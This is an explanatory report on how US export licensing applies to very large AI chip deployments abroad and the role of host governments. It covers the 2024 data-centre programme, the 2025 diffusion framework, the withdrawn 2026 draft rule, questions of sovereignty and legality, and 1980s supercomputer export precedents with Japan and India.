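# Host governments and very large AI chip deployments abroad: export approval, precedents and sovereignty

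## How chip exports are licensed and what a host government can add

Companies and governments outside the United States are building large data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), and most of them use chips designed by American firms. American export law therefore gives the US government a say in where the chips go. The *supplier government* is the one whose export law covers the technology, here usually the United States. A modest order usually involves only the seller, the buyer and the US Commerce Department. For very large orders, US officials have sometimes also wanted a commitment from the *host government*, the government of the country where the chips will be installed. A US draft rule of early 2026, soon withdrawn, would have required the host government to take part once one company owned more than 200,000 top-end chips in the country.

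An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. A single chip would take far too long to train a large model, so operators combine thousands of them into a cluster. They put the chips in racks, connect them with very fast networking so that they can all work on one job, and supply the electricity and cooling this takes. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that computing capacity cannot be moved freely, because power, cooling and network delay tie it to particular places. A cluster is therefore harder for a smuggler to hide than a crate of chips, and the company that built it cannot easily take it home if relations with the local government go bad.

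Buyers choose American designs mostly because no others match them. US firms design most advanced AI chips, though factories in Taiwan make most of them. *Sovereign AI* (2025) counts dependence on US firms among the main obstacles to national autonomy in AI. Nvidia is the largest of these firms, and press reports gave the draft rule's thresholds in terms of its GB300 chip. AI developers have also spent well over a decade writing software that runs best on Nvidia's hardware.

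### From the exporter to the data centre

An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer, often with conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for chips. The exporter applies, and may be the chip designer, a firm that assembles servers or a cloud company shipping equipment to its own foreign site. The application names the buyer and the end user, and for advanced AI chips the exporter must attach purchase orders, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. Officials judge each application on its facts and consider, among other things, whether the goods could strengthen a country's military enough to upset the balance in its region, according to eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability* as it stood in June 2026. BIS can also approve a trusted buyer in advance as a *validated end user*, who then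 receives controlled items without a licence for each shipment.

Much of a licence's force comes from its conditions, which can be detailed. Under a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China and Macau at most half the volume of a product that it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network. For high-performance computers going to certain more sensitive countries, the regulations require a security plan signed by the end user, and this commitment, like the others, comes from a company.

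American control continues after delivery. The regulations cover exports from the United States, as well as re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers to a new user inside the same foreign country, which are together called *retransfer*. Where a licence requirement applies, a data-centre owner who wants to sell used servers to a neighbour needs American permission, just as the original seller did. This gives the supplier government a *consent right*, a right to approve later uses or transfers of what it supplied. The controls exist to stop *diversion*, the passing of an exported item, or of its use, to someone the licence does not allow.

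The United States claims jurisdiction over goods abroad on two grounds. US-origin items stay subject to US export law wherever they are. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to certain items that foreign factories make with American technology or software, including chips from Taiwan, even if the items were never in the United States. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, records that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced computing when it rewrote other parts of its regulations in November 2026.

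*Remote access* is the use of chips over a network by a customer somewhere else, as in cloud rental. For years BIS did not regard it as an export, so a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a chip could rent the same chip in a third country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS narrowed this large gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule, which replaces the term AI with "Super Intelligence" (SI). A foreign data centre's owner or operator now needs a licence to supply large volumes of computing to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, even if it begins doing so long after the chips arrived. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of some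 earlier deployments "contestable", so how far back the rule reaches is open to argument.

### Which countries need a licence

As of December 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to countries in three official lists: Country Groups D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargo). The November rule restored that requirement and extended it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though in those five a buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States is exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Group D includes China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Armenia and Vietnam. The United Arab Emirates is not in Group D in the August 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, so a location there does not alone trigger the requirement, and neither does one in Japan, India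 or most of Europe. But companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau need a licence even for their sites in other countries, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in guidance of 31 May.

### Why a company's promise may not be enough

Suppose a local firm receives 50,000 chips after promising to keep them in one building and use them only for approved customers. Two years later, American officials hear that a tenth of the chips have left. They can write to the firm, refuse it further chips, or put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need special permission to receive American goods. But US officials have no police powers in the host country, so they need its government's help to enter the building and count the racks, or to arrest the people who took the chips.

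*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the grounds on which international law lets a state claim jurisdiction. Under the territorial principle, a state governs conduct on its own soil. Under the nationality principle, it may also give orders to its own citizens and companies abroad. An American cloud company with a data centre in Asia is therefore answerable to both governments. Neither principle gives the US government jurisdiction over a local company there, so it is left with its claim over the chips themselves. A claim does not guarantee control, which Richardson and colleagues stress depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between the states.

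The difficulty is greater when the buyer is state-owned, because the government that controls the firm has not signed the licence conditions, and no wording in the firm's promise can bind that government. It could replace the firm's managers, order them to open the cluster to its intelligence service, or pass a law that overrides the contract, and a foreign court may hesitate to rule against it.

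Company promises still have some value. A firm that expects to need the next generation of chips has a strong reason to keep its word, and a large American operator could lose its whole business at home. The exemption for US-headquartered buyers in the five added countries makes most sense on that reasoning, because the buyer's nationality provides some of the assurance that a host government might otherwise provide. The threat of losing future supply is much weaker against a shell company set up for a single order. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore also warned governments of possible penalties for countries that "tolerate evasion".

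### Six roles for the host

A host government can supply some things that a company cannot. It has six main ways of taking part, and most arrangements use only some of them.

1. It can give assurances. A *government-to-government assurance* is a promise by the host government to the supplier government about how exported technology will be used, guarded and checked. It commits the state as well as the firm, so it can outlast the sale or bankruptcy of the buyer, and a breach becomes a matter between governments.
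2. It can certify the end use. Before shipment, an official confirms that the buyer is real, that the site exists and that the stated purpose is true. A local ministry can consult company registers and land records far more easily than an official in Washington. The certificate is worth little if the ministry never refuses one.
3. It can enforce, through customs officers who stop crates at the port and prosecutors who charge the smugglers. This usually needs a local law, since a breach of American export rules is not automatically a crime elsewhere.
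4. It can admit inspectors. An *end-use check* is a visit or inspection to confirm that an exported item is where it should be and that its owner uses it as promised. The host may let American officials in, go with them, or do the checking itself and report. Counting chips will not reveal who is using them from another country, so a check against remote misuse also needs the operator's customer records.
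5. It can invest, by putting public money, land or electricity into the cluster, or by placing money in the supplier's own economy as part of the bargain.
6. It can protect the site against theft, sabotage, spying and, in some regions, missiles.

A government's investment in a data centre can conflict with its policing roles. If it owns part of the data centre and also certifies the customers, it is vouching for itself, and it loses revenue each time it turns a customer away. But a government with billions in a project also has a lot to lose if American supplies stop. Which incentive is stronger probably depends on how visible a breach would be, and therefore on who does the checking.

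### Sovereignty over the site, the operator and the chip supply

Host governments often describe their clusters as "sovereign", and critics of export conditions say the conditions infringe sovereignty. The word can mean legal authority over what happens on a state's territory, or practical freedom from another state's decisions. A country can have the first without the second, as when it has every legal power over a data centre that stops being useful because a foreign government has refused a licence.

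Definitions of sovereignty differ in how much a country must control. *Sovereign AI* uses a demanding definition that includes owning data centres and even chip fabrication. Hardly any state would meet it, and even the United States would struggle because so much of its chip production is in Taiwan. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a range, from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. The range is more useful here because a host government negotiating over chips is choosing a point on it. It helps to consider control of the site, the operator and the chip supply separately.

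A host government has control over the site because it is on the host's territory. The host grants the building permit, connects the power, taxes the owner and can send in the police. Many national policies rely on territory alone, requiring data or computers to stay inside the country on the assumption that control follows. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites empirical studies in which location exaggerated actual control, which also depended on ownership and supply chains.

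Control of the operator means control of the company that runs the machines or sells the cloud service, and that company decides who logs in. The best numbers on operators come from Richardson and colleagues, who collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024, and recorded each operator's nationality. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, used as a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value and domestic companies 11%.

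The 48% American share is measured against the value of all projects, including the 36% with no identifiable operator. Among projects with a known operator, the American share was about three quarters. The unidentified projects may be more local than the rest, because the researchers began from a list of well-known providers, many of them American, and a small local operator is easier to miss than Microsoft. Some projects may never have opened, and the data end before the biggest deals of 2025 and 2026. Even so, a large share of what governments call sovereign computing is subject to a second government's laws through its operator. Both the United States and China have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored.

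A host can remove that second claim by using a local operator, but it still has to get chips. Controlling the supply means being able to obtain chips, replace those that fail and buy the next generation without another state's permission, and almost no host can do this. Since November 2026, the supplier's leverage over some customers also extends to what the operator does with chips already installed. The definition in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, the ability to run AI systems "without excessive reliance on external actors", leaves open how much reliance is excessive.

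The main disagreement over host involvement is whether it weakens the host's sovereignty. Critics at home can fairly say that a government that admits foreign inspectors gives up some of the full authority it had over the site. Defenders of the deal would answer that the country never controlled the chip supply, and that a negotiated agreement may at least give it predictable deliveries and someone to complain to, neither of which it gets from a licence between an exporter and a company. These benefits depend largely on whether the supplier government has made binding commitments. The host has some bargaining power through its land, permits and, above all, electricity, which AI companies need in very large amounts.

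### Five questions for every case

Governments have made such bargains over AI chips, supercomputers, reactors, rockets and weapons, and the same five questions apply to each.

1. What triggers the host government's involvement? It may be a number of chips, a type of technology, the country's place on a list, or simply a political decision.
2. What does the host promise, and does the promise bind the state or only a company?
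3. What does it receive in return, and can the supplier government take it back?
4. Who checks that the host and the buyer keep their promises, and what can the checkers see?
5. What happens in a dispute: consultation, arbitration, or an end to deliveries on the supplier's word alone?

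## US rules and drafts, 2024 to 2026: when host governments would be brought in

Between October 2024 and March 2026, the US Commerce Department drew up three schemes that involved host governments in chip exports under different conditions. Under the 2024 scheme for data centres, the host government became involved when a company in its country applied for trusted status. The framework of January 2025 let a government double its country's quota by making a voluntary commitment. The draft rule of early 2026 would have required the host government to take part when exports exceeded a certain number of chips. The department never enforced the framework and withdrew the draft rule before publishing it.

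### Trusted data centres, October 2024

The validated end user programme, which approves trusted buyers in advance, originally covered only sites in China and India. On 2 October 2024 BIS opened it to data centres in most other countries where advanced chip exports then needed a licence, excluding those under a US arms embargo. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024) lists Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Egypt, Pakistan and Vietnam among the eligible countries.

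Under the text in the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to submit a list of current and potential customers, an account of any dealings with blacklisted organisations, its plans for physical and computer security, and an explanation of how much computing each use would take. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then decided whether to approve the application. An approved operator had to admit US officials for on-site reviews and report twice a year on its stock of chips, its customers and what they used the computing for. It could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and the US government could suspend or revoke the approval.

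The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the host government's part in three slightly different ways. The preamble, which explains the rule, said that the committee would consider whether the host country had given assurances about safe and secure use, and that an interested company's "national government will need to engage" the Commerce and State Departments to give them. The binding paragraph on eligibility, § 748.15(a)(3), covers only the host's own export controls and its support for multilateral control regimes, and doesn't mention assurances. The BIS press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), said that the programme "may include" assurances by the host government.

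A company whose government refused to help could have argued that it was still eligible under the binding text. It would probably have lost, because the listed factors are open-ended and the committee could consider anything else it liked. Officials could therefore decide how strictly to require the host's promise. The phrase "its national government" is also imprecise. It fits a Saudi company in Saudi Arabia, but the national government of an American cloud company operating there is the United States, which cannot promise anything about Saudi police or Saudi law. BIS presumably meant the host government.

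The scheme had no size threshold, so small and very large data centres faced the same review. BIS expected about ten applications in total. With so few applications, officials can negotiate assurances with a handful of governments, but it would be hard to do this for every large chip order worldwide.

### Country quotas, January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. How easily a buyer could get one, or avoid needing one, depended on its country's group. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) sets out the three:

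- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy for sites there without a licence, once they had certified how they would use the chips.
- Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. BIS would presume that it should refuse.
- Tier 2 was everyone else, which took in most US trading partners, among them Poland, Israel, India and the Gulf states. BIS would presume approval until the country had used up a quota, and then refuse.

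BIS set each Tier 2 country's quota at 790 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP), a measure of raw speed. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it performs each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The quota therefore equaled almost exactly 50,000 H100s, the figure that officials used in public.

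A government could double the quota to 1.58 billion TPP, about 100,000 chips, by signing an arrangement with the United States. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such an arrangement would align the country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with American ones. A country might have to change its own export law, which goes further than a promise about particular chips. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 chips) a year for each buyer, needed no licence and did not count towards the quota.

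Companies could get far more chips than countries could. A firm with its headquarters in a Tier 2 country could apply to become a national validated end user, with an allowance of 100,000 chips by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 by the end of 2027, according to Steptoe (2025), a law firm's briefing. The limit was meant to keep those countries at least a year behind the most advanced computing capacity. A firm from Tier 1 could become a universal validated end user, which could put up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing power in any single Tier 2 country and up to 25% in all of them together. American firms also had to keep at least half of that power in the United States. To put 200,000 chips into one Tier 2 country under the 7% rule, a company would have needed nearly 2.9 million chips of the same kind worldwide.

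The government promise therefore mattered least for the largest projects. Poland's government could sign an arrangement and gain 50,000 chips for the whole country, while one approved Polish company could eventually own 320,000. According to the White House summary, those company allowances depend on the company's security standards, and government arrangements affect only the country quota. The designers seem to have trusted inspected companies more than governments, or at least found them easier to deal with.

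Most critics focused on Tier 2, arguing that its quotas would push undecided countries towards Chinese suppliers and that placing friends such as Poland and Israel in that tier insulted them. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration dropped the framework. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) recorded. The repeal took another eighteen months, and the framework stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until then. Steptoe expected the replacement to rely on deals between governments, and warned that the administration could tighten licensing to have something to trade.

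### The draft of early 2026 and its size bands

BIS titled its draft replacement "AI Action Plan Implementation", after the administration's July 2025 AI policy plan. The draft appeared on the list of rules under White House review on 26 February 2026. According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, the text was 129 pages long and was the agency's sixth version. BIS never published it, so what outsiders know comes from journalists who saw documents or spoke to people who had.

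On 5 March, Bloomberg was the first to report a rule under which companies would need permission for virtually all AI chip exports, including those to allies (Bloomberg Government, *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales*, 2026). *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, analyses the press coverage and gives the same bands as Bloomberg. Also on 5 March, Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported different bands, based on a document they had seen.

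| Size of deployment | Bloomberg's bands, as in Fudan University | Reuters' bands, from Alper and Nellis |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Light review, probably an exemption with conditions | A licence could still apply. The exemption requires the seller to monitor the chips and the buyer to accept software that stops them joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | US approval before the licence application, with business disclosures and possible inspections | Government-to-government assurances |
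| Up to 200,000 | The same | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| Above that | For one owner in one country: host government security assurances and "matching" investment in US AI | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

By Bloomberg's account, which gave thresholds in GB300 chips, host governments would have been involved in only a handful of giant projects. By Reuters' account, they would have been involved in every deployment too large for the exemption, including most commercial AI data centres. The accounts also differ on the largest deployments, where Bloomberg's conditions all apply together and Reuters' are alternatives. There were six versions of the draft, so the reporters may have read different ones. Both may also be right about the same text, if a short written assurance was enough for 50,000 chips and the host had to negotiate in person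 only above 200,000. People outside the government would need to see the document to settle this.

"Matching" suggests a dollar invested in the United States for each dollar spent on the foreign cluster, but none of the press accounts gives a ratio or specifies whether the state or the buyer would pay, or whether money already promised would count. The Commerce Department cited its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE as the model it wanted to formalise. According to the White House, the UAE committed in its May 2025 agreement to invest in, build or finance US data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, which is in effect a one-to-one match by capacity. Fudan University puts the UAE's wider pledge, which covers American energy as well as AI, at about $1.4 trillion over ten years, compared with an approval for at most 35,000 chips.

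The White House quickly disowned the draft. One official told Axios that it did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls, and another called it "a very, very early set of ideas". An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0", an embarrassing comparison to Biden's framework, which the Commerce Department had just denounced as "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". People who had seen the draft told Reuters that it also looked quite burdensome.

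The Commerce Department withdrew the rule on Friday 13 March without giving a reason on the government website. The only explanation quoted in Freifeld's Reuters report (2026) is a former official's view that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration. An official told Bloomberg that the text had been a draft and the discussions preliminary (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Industry pressure and the president's preference for deciding such matters deal by deal are both plausible parts of the explanation. A published rule with fixed bands would have limited his discretion as well as the buyers'.

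### What 200,000 chips amount to

Nvidia's GB300 racks hold 72 chips each. Ynetnews' *NVIDIA unveils Vera Rubin AI platform for next-gen agents* describes the same number per rack for Rubin, the next generation. With either generation, 200,000 chips would fill 2,778 racks.

The best guide to how much electricity such a deployment would need is a plan of almost exactly the same size. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that four companies would install more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) reports estimates of 450 to 500 megawatts for the whole plan. For 200,000 chips, that is 2.25 to 2.5 kilowatts each, or 162 to 180 kilowatts a rack. The same newspaper also reports an estimate of "more than 150,000" Blackwell and Rubin processors, and if the true number is near 150,000, the figure rises to between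 3 and 3.3 kilowatts a chip. On these estimates, a deployment at the draft's threshold would draw between 450 and 670 megawatts, or roughly half a gigawatt, which is about half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

At that scale the host government is involved regardless of what American law requires, because it has to approve the power supply. Israel's electricity regulator stopped issuing licences to data centre developers in July 2026 and had not resumed when Nvidia made its announcement.

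The Israeli plan is estimated to cost $25 billion to $30 billion, or $125,000 to $150,000 for each of its 200,000 chips. For an earlier Saudi order, Bank of America estimated $700 million for 18,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, the family that includes the GB300, and about $7 billion for some 200,000 over five years, according to Globes' *Nvidia Israel to benefit from huge Saudi deal*. That is $35,000 to $39,000 a chip, or $7 billion to $8 billion for 200,000. A price rise alone can't explain the gap. The Israeli estimate probably includes networking and other equipment around the chips, though Globes gives no breakdown.

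A dollar-for-dollar matching rule would therefore have cost the investor $7 billion to $30 billion for a single deployment at the threshold, depending on whether officials based the match on the price of the chips or of the whole project. That might be an ordinary investment for a Gulf sovereign wealth fund, but it would be one of the largest the Portuguese or Malaysian state had ever made abroad.

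### One owner, one country

Bloomberg's version of the test counts only the chips that one company owns in one country. Real projects often do not meet both conditions.

Nscale, a British cloud company, has a contract to supply Microsoft with the capacity of about 200,000 GB300 chips. Fudan University uses it as an example of a European project that the draft would have opened to American scrutiny. But Nscale planned to put roughly half of the chips in Texas, where they would not count as exports, and split the other 100,000 or so among Norway, Britain and Portugal. On Bloomberg's account of the draft, Nscale would have needed US approval for each European site, but no host government would have had to do anything. On Reuters' account, the three European governments might each have had to give assurances, because each country's share is well above 1,000 chips.

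The Israeli plan would put more than 200,000 chips in the country, split among four operators (Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI). Globes estimates that SDS will take about half, or 100,000 chips, by 2029. Israel's government would not have had to take part, because the largest owner would hold only half the threshold number, even though the country's total exceeded it. Under the January 2025 framework, by contrast, Israel was in Tier 2, so the operators would have exhausted its quota early unless they had obtained validated status.

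Neither Nscale nor the Israeli operators arranged their business to avoid a rule that did not exist. A company that wanted to avoid one could do so easily:

- A developer planning 300,000 chips could set up two companies that own 150,000 each, in neighbouring buildings on the same power supply.
- It could sell the chips to investors and lease them back, so that the firm running the cluster owned none.
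- A single customer could rent capacity from several owners and train one model across all of it.
- It could build 190,000 chips on each side of a border.

BIS has addressed some of these gaps in other rules. The 2025 framework counted a universal validated end user's chips together with those of its parents and subsidiaries, which deals with the first trick if the two companies have the same parent. The November 2026 rule on remote access adds up computing across "linked data centers", sites that share work over a network as though they were one, as Morrison Foerster explains. A rule built that way would catch neighbouring buildings with unrelated owners. It would also be more complex to apply, because an official can look up an owner in a company register but needs engineering records to decide whether two sites are linked. None of the press accounts describes how the 2026 draft would have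 treated subsidiaries, leases or linked sites. The timing of purchases raises the same difficulty, because a firm with 190,000 chips that orders 20,000 more crosses the line only if officials add the new order to the chips it has already installed.

### A fixed number and faster chips

Chip counts also become a worse measure of computing capacity as chips improve. According to Ynetnews, Nvidia said that its Rubin racks could train large mixture-of-experts models, a common type, with a quarter as many chips as its Blackwell generation needed. By that figure, 50,000 Rubin chips could do the same training as 200,000 Blackwell chips. If the draft had counted all chips equally, an owner using Rubin chips could have matched the training capacity of a threshold number of Blackwell chips while staying at a quarter of the threshold. Fudan University describes the lowest band as covering GB300s "or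 chips with equivalent computing capacity", so the drafters had probably seen the problem. They would still have had to choose a measure of equivalence, and a manufacturer's figure for one favourable task would be a poor legal standard.

TPP is such a measure, and it also allows a comparison between the schemes. By Nvidia's specification, a GB300 performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second on four-bit numbers. This gives it a TPP of about 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100. At that rating, the 2026 threshold of 200,000 chips comes to 12 billion TPP, which is about fifteen times the quota of a Tier 2 country in 2025 and more than twice the largest allowance a national company could have reached by the end of 2027. Even the smallest band is more generous than its chip count makes it look, since 1,000 GB300s have over twice the TPP of the 1,700 older chips that the framework allowed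 without a licence.

A limit set in TPP has the opposite problem to a limit on the number of chips, because it allows fewer chips as each chip becomes more powerful. The 2025 country quota of 790 million TPP was enough for 50,000 H100s but covers only about 13,000 GB300s. BIS had tried to allow for this by raising the company allowances each year. Any fixed limit needs regular revision of this kind, and BIS might not keep up, since it took eighteen months to repeal a rule it had already abandoned.

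### Security measure or bargaining position

The first security argument for the draft is that BIS would learn where almost every advanced chip went, because every export would need a licence. Under rules that depend on destination, it learns much less about shipments to unlisted countries. Saif Khan, a national security official under Biden who later joined the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the rule could help counter diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure.

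The evidence on smuggling supports the lower bands much better than the top one. Steptoe cites a 2023 estimate by the Center for a New American Security that smugglers might bring up to 12,500 chips a year into China, though the true number could be far higher. Smugglers use subsidiaries, third countries and redirected orders, all of which work with batches far smaller than 200,000 chips. A half-gigawatt site watched by its power company is an unlikely source of smuggled chips. A better security reason to involve a host government at that size is that the cluster could train a leading AI model, so the United States would care a great deal about who used it, who could break into it and whether the host might one day seize it. Yet the draft that Reuters saw left out model weights, which Biden's framework had covered. Model weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained AI system, and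 they are the most valuable thing a thief could take from such a site.

Khan also made the main criticism of the draft, which was that its worldwide scope raised the concern that the administration meant to use the controls "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security". Biden's officials had exempted 18 allies on the ground that their governments already protected technology well. The 2026 draft put Norway and Saudi Arabia in the same bands, though no obvious new danger in Norway explains the change. The administration was open about its interest in bargaining. The Commerce Department held up deals in which both Gulf states had agreed to invest in the United States, and Axios reported that Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries.

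Some of the draft's conditions withstand Khan's charge better than others. An assurance gives the supplier government someone to hold responsible, and a visit can establish whether the chips are still there, so a security official could defend either one even for an ally. The investment condition is harder to defend, because money invested in an American data centre does not guard a cluster in Narvik. A host with billions in the United States arguably has more to lose by breaking its word. That argument has some force for a government with a short record of cooperation, but it is weak for a treaty ally that already has far more at stake. The investment condition looks like trade policy attached to a security rule, and it gave Khan's charge most of its strength.

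A Fudan University paper goes further, arguing that inspections would turn foreign data centres into something like American enclaves and make allies choose between digital sovereignty and advanced computing. The enclave comparison overstates inspectors' power, because they could check the chips but would have no authority to operate them. The paper's point about commercial secrets is stronger, because a cloud company that had to name its customers to the US government might lose some of them, and one that refused would probably get no chips.

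### Whether the law allows an investment condition

BIS gets its powers over chips from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets BIS require licences and, as BIS paraphrases it in the 2024 data centre rule, take "any other action necessary" to carry out the act, provided the law does not otherwise prohibit that action. The act also bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, and the Constitution bars any tax or duty on goods exported from a state, but neither provision was written to address foreign investment pledges.

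In the narrow sense, a fee is money that an applicant pays to the government. Under the draft, the applicant would usually have been Nvidia or a server maker, the investor would have been a foreign state or buyer, and the money would have gone into data centres, not the Treasury, so on that reading the ban does not apply. An opponent would reply that the investment is still a fee in substance, because officials would refuse the licence unless somebody paid. This argument is stronger if the rule sets a ratio, because a payment that rises with the value of the exported goods looks more like a duty on them. Leaving out the ratio may have made the draft legally safer as well as more useful in negotiation.

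A broader objection is that the act does not name raising investment for the domestic AI industry as a purpose of export controls. Congress wrote that the government should use the controls only as far as necessary to protect national security, to advance US foreign policy significantly or to meet international obligations. Government lawyers would answer that American leadership in technology is a matter of national security, as the act recognises, and that courts rarely second-guess such judgements.

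A challenger would have trouble getting that far. The act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before issuing a rule and from most ordinary court review of its decisions, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and the argument that the agency acted wholly outside its powers. Nvidia would also hesitate to sue the office that approves its exports. The administration could avoid the question by agreeing the investment in a separate trade deal and then granting the licences at its discretion. Such an informal bargain would be much harder to challenge than an explicit investment condition in a regulation, which is open to serious legal doubt.

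### After the withdrawal

The Commerce Department had not revived the size bands by early December 2026. Three days after the withdrawal, it opened a new phase of its American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of US companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models and security. Fudan University treats the programme as a separate policy that had been running in parallel. The programme places no general duty on host governments.

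By late August officials were preparing a narrower rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* relayed a report that it would deal with Chinese use of servers in countries such as Thailand and Singapore, and noted doubts about whether the department had the authority to issue it. The result was the November 2026 rule, which formally repealed Biden's framework. BIS had produced six versions of the withdrawn draft, but it had evidently lost control of the subject. It issued the November rule, but officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

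The November rule also has a numerical threshold, but it is far lower and has a different purpose. The rule requires a licence for remote access above 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 200 GB300s. Only computing supplied to the restricted customers counts towards this threshold, however many chips the site has.

For the largest deployments, the administration returned to individual deals. Dow Jones' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reported that on 23 November the administration approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, with up to 200,000 for data centres owned by American companies and the rest for a state-owned Qatari firm. Because the chips were split this way, even this order might not have put any single owner above the threshold in the abandoned draft.

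## Supercomputer exports from the 1980s to the 2000s

Supercomputers raised a similar problem in the 1980s. The leading maker, Cray Research, was American, and a machine that could forecast the weather could also help to design a nuclear warhead. US officials attached conditions to individual machines and asked some host governments to give assurances about them. They also set a speed above which an export needed a licence, and had to keep changing it.

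### Two suppliers and one set of rules

In the mid-1980s almost every supercomputer came from the United States or Japan. Buyers who disliked American conditions could buy from Japan instead, so the conditions would work only if Japan imposed them too. In 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, describes this as the first international attempt to control supercomputers specifically to stop the spread of weapons. The agreement supplemented CoCom, the Western group that restricted sales to the Soviet bloc, by covering non-communist buyers such as India.

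The suppliers also accepted limits on access to supercomputers at home. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), the record of a meeting that August, mentions an existing international ban on access by nationals of countries on CoCom's list. Japan had already refused three dozen visa applications to enforce the ban, while American agencies were still trying to agree on their own policy.

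In June 1991 the White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1991), announced a common definition of a supercomputer as any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of peak arithmetic speed. Sales to countries of concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, required strict safeguards against misuse, and the two governments would consult each other before every such sale.

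The two governments were also commercial rivals, which strained the arrangement. In 1993 the United States raised its threshold to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's agreement. Japan protested and raised its own only to 1,500. As US officials prepared the next increase, the State Department considered ending the accord unless Japan agreed to an "acceptable" level, according to a memo quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*. The Wisconsin Project campaigned against looser controls, but the memo's reasoning is plausible. If the threshold rose so high that only American firms sold machines above it, the United States would hardly need Japan's cooperation.

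### India's weather computer

President Reagan promised in 1985 to sell India high technology, and India asked for at least two supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, from December 1986, a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while slower machines took more than 150 hours, by which time over six of the ten days had passed. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or help India's own weapons programmes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

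The talks were deadlocked for a year, largely over control of the computer room. Washington wanted Americans to operate the machine and to make surprise inspections, and India objected that both would infringe its sovereignty. Negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. They kept the text secret, but the Monitor reported that the United States was widely believed to have dropped both demands. India had also shown interest in a Japanese model. The United States and Japan had agreed on rules for competing over the order, but Washington soon complained that Japan was breaking them.

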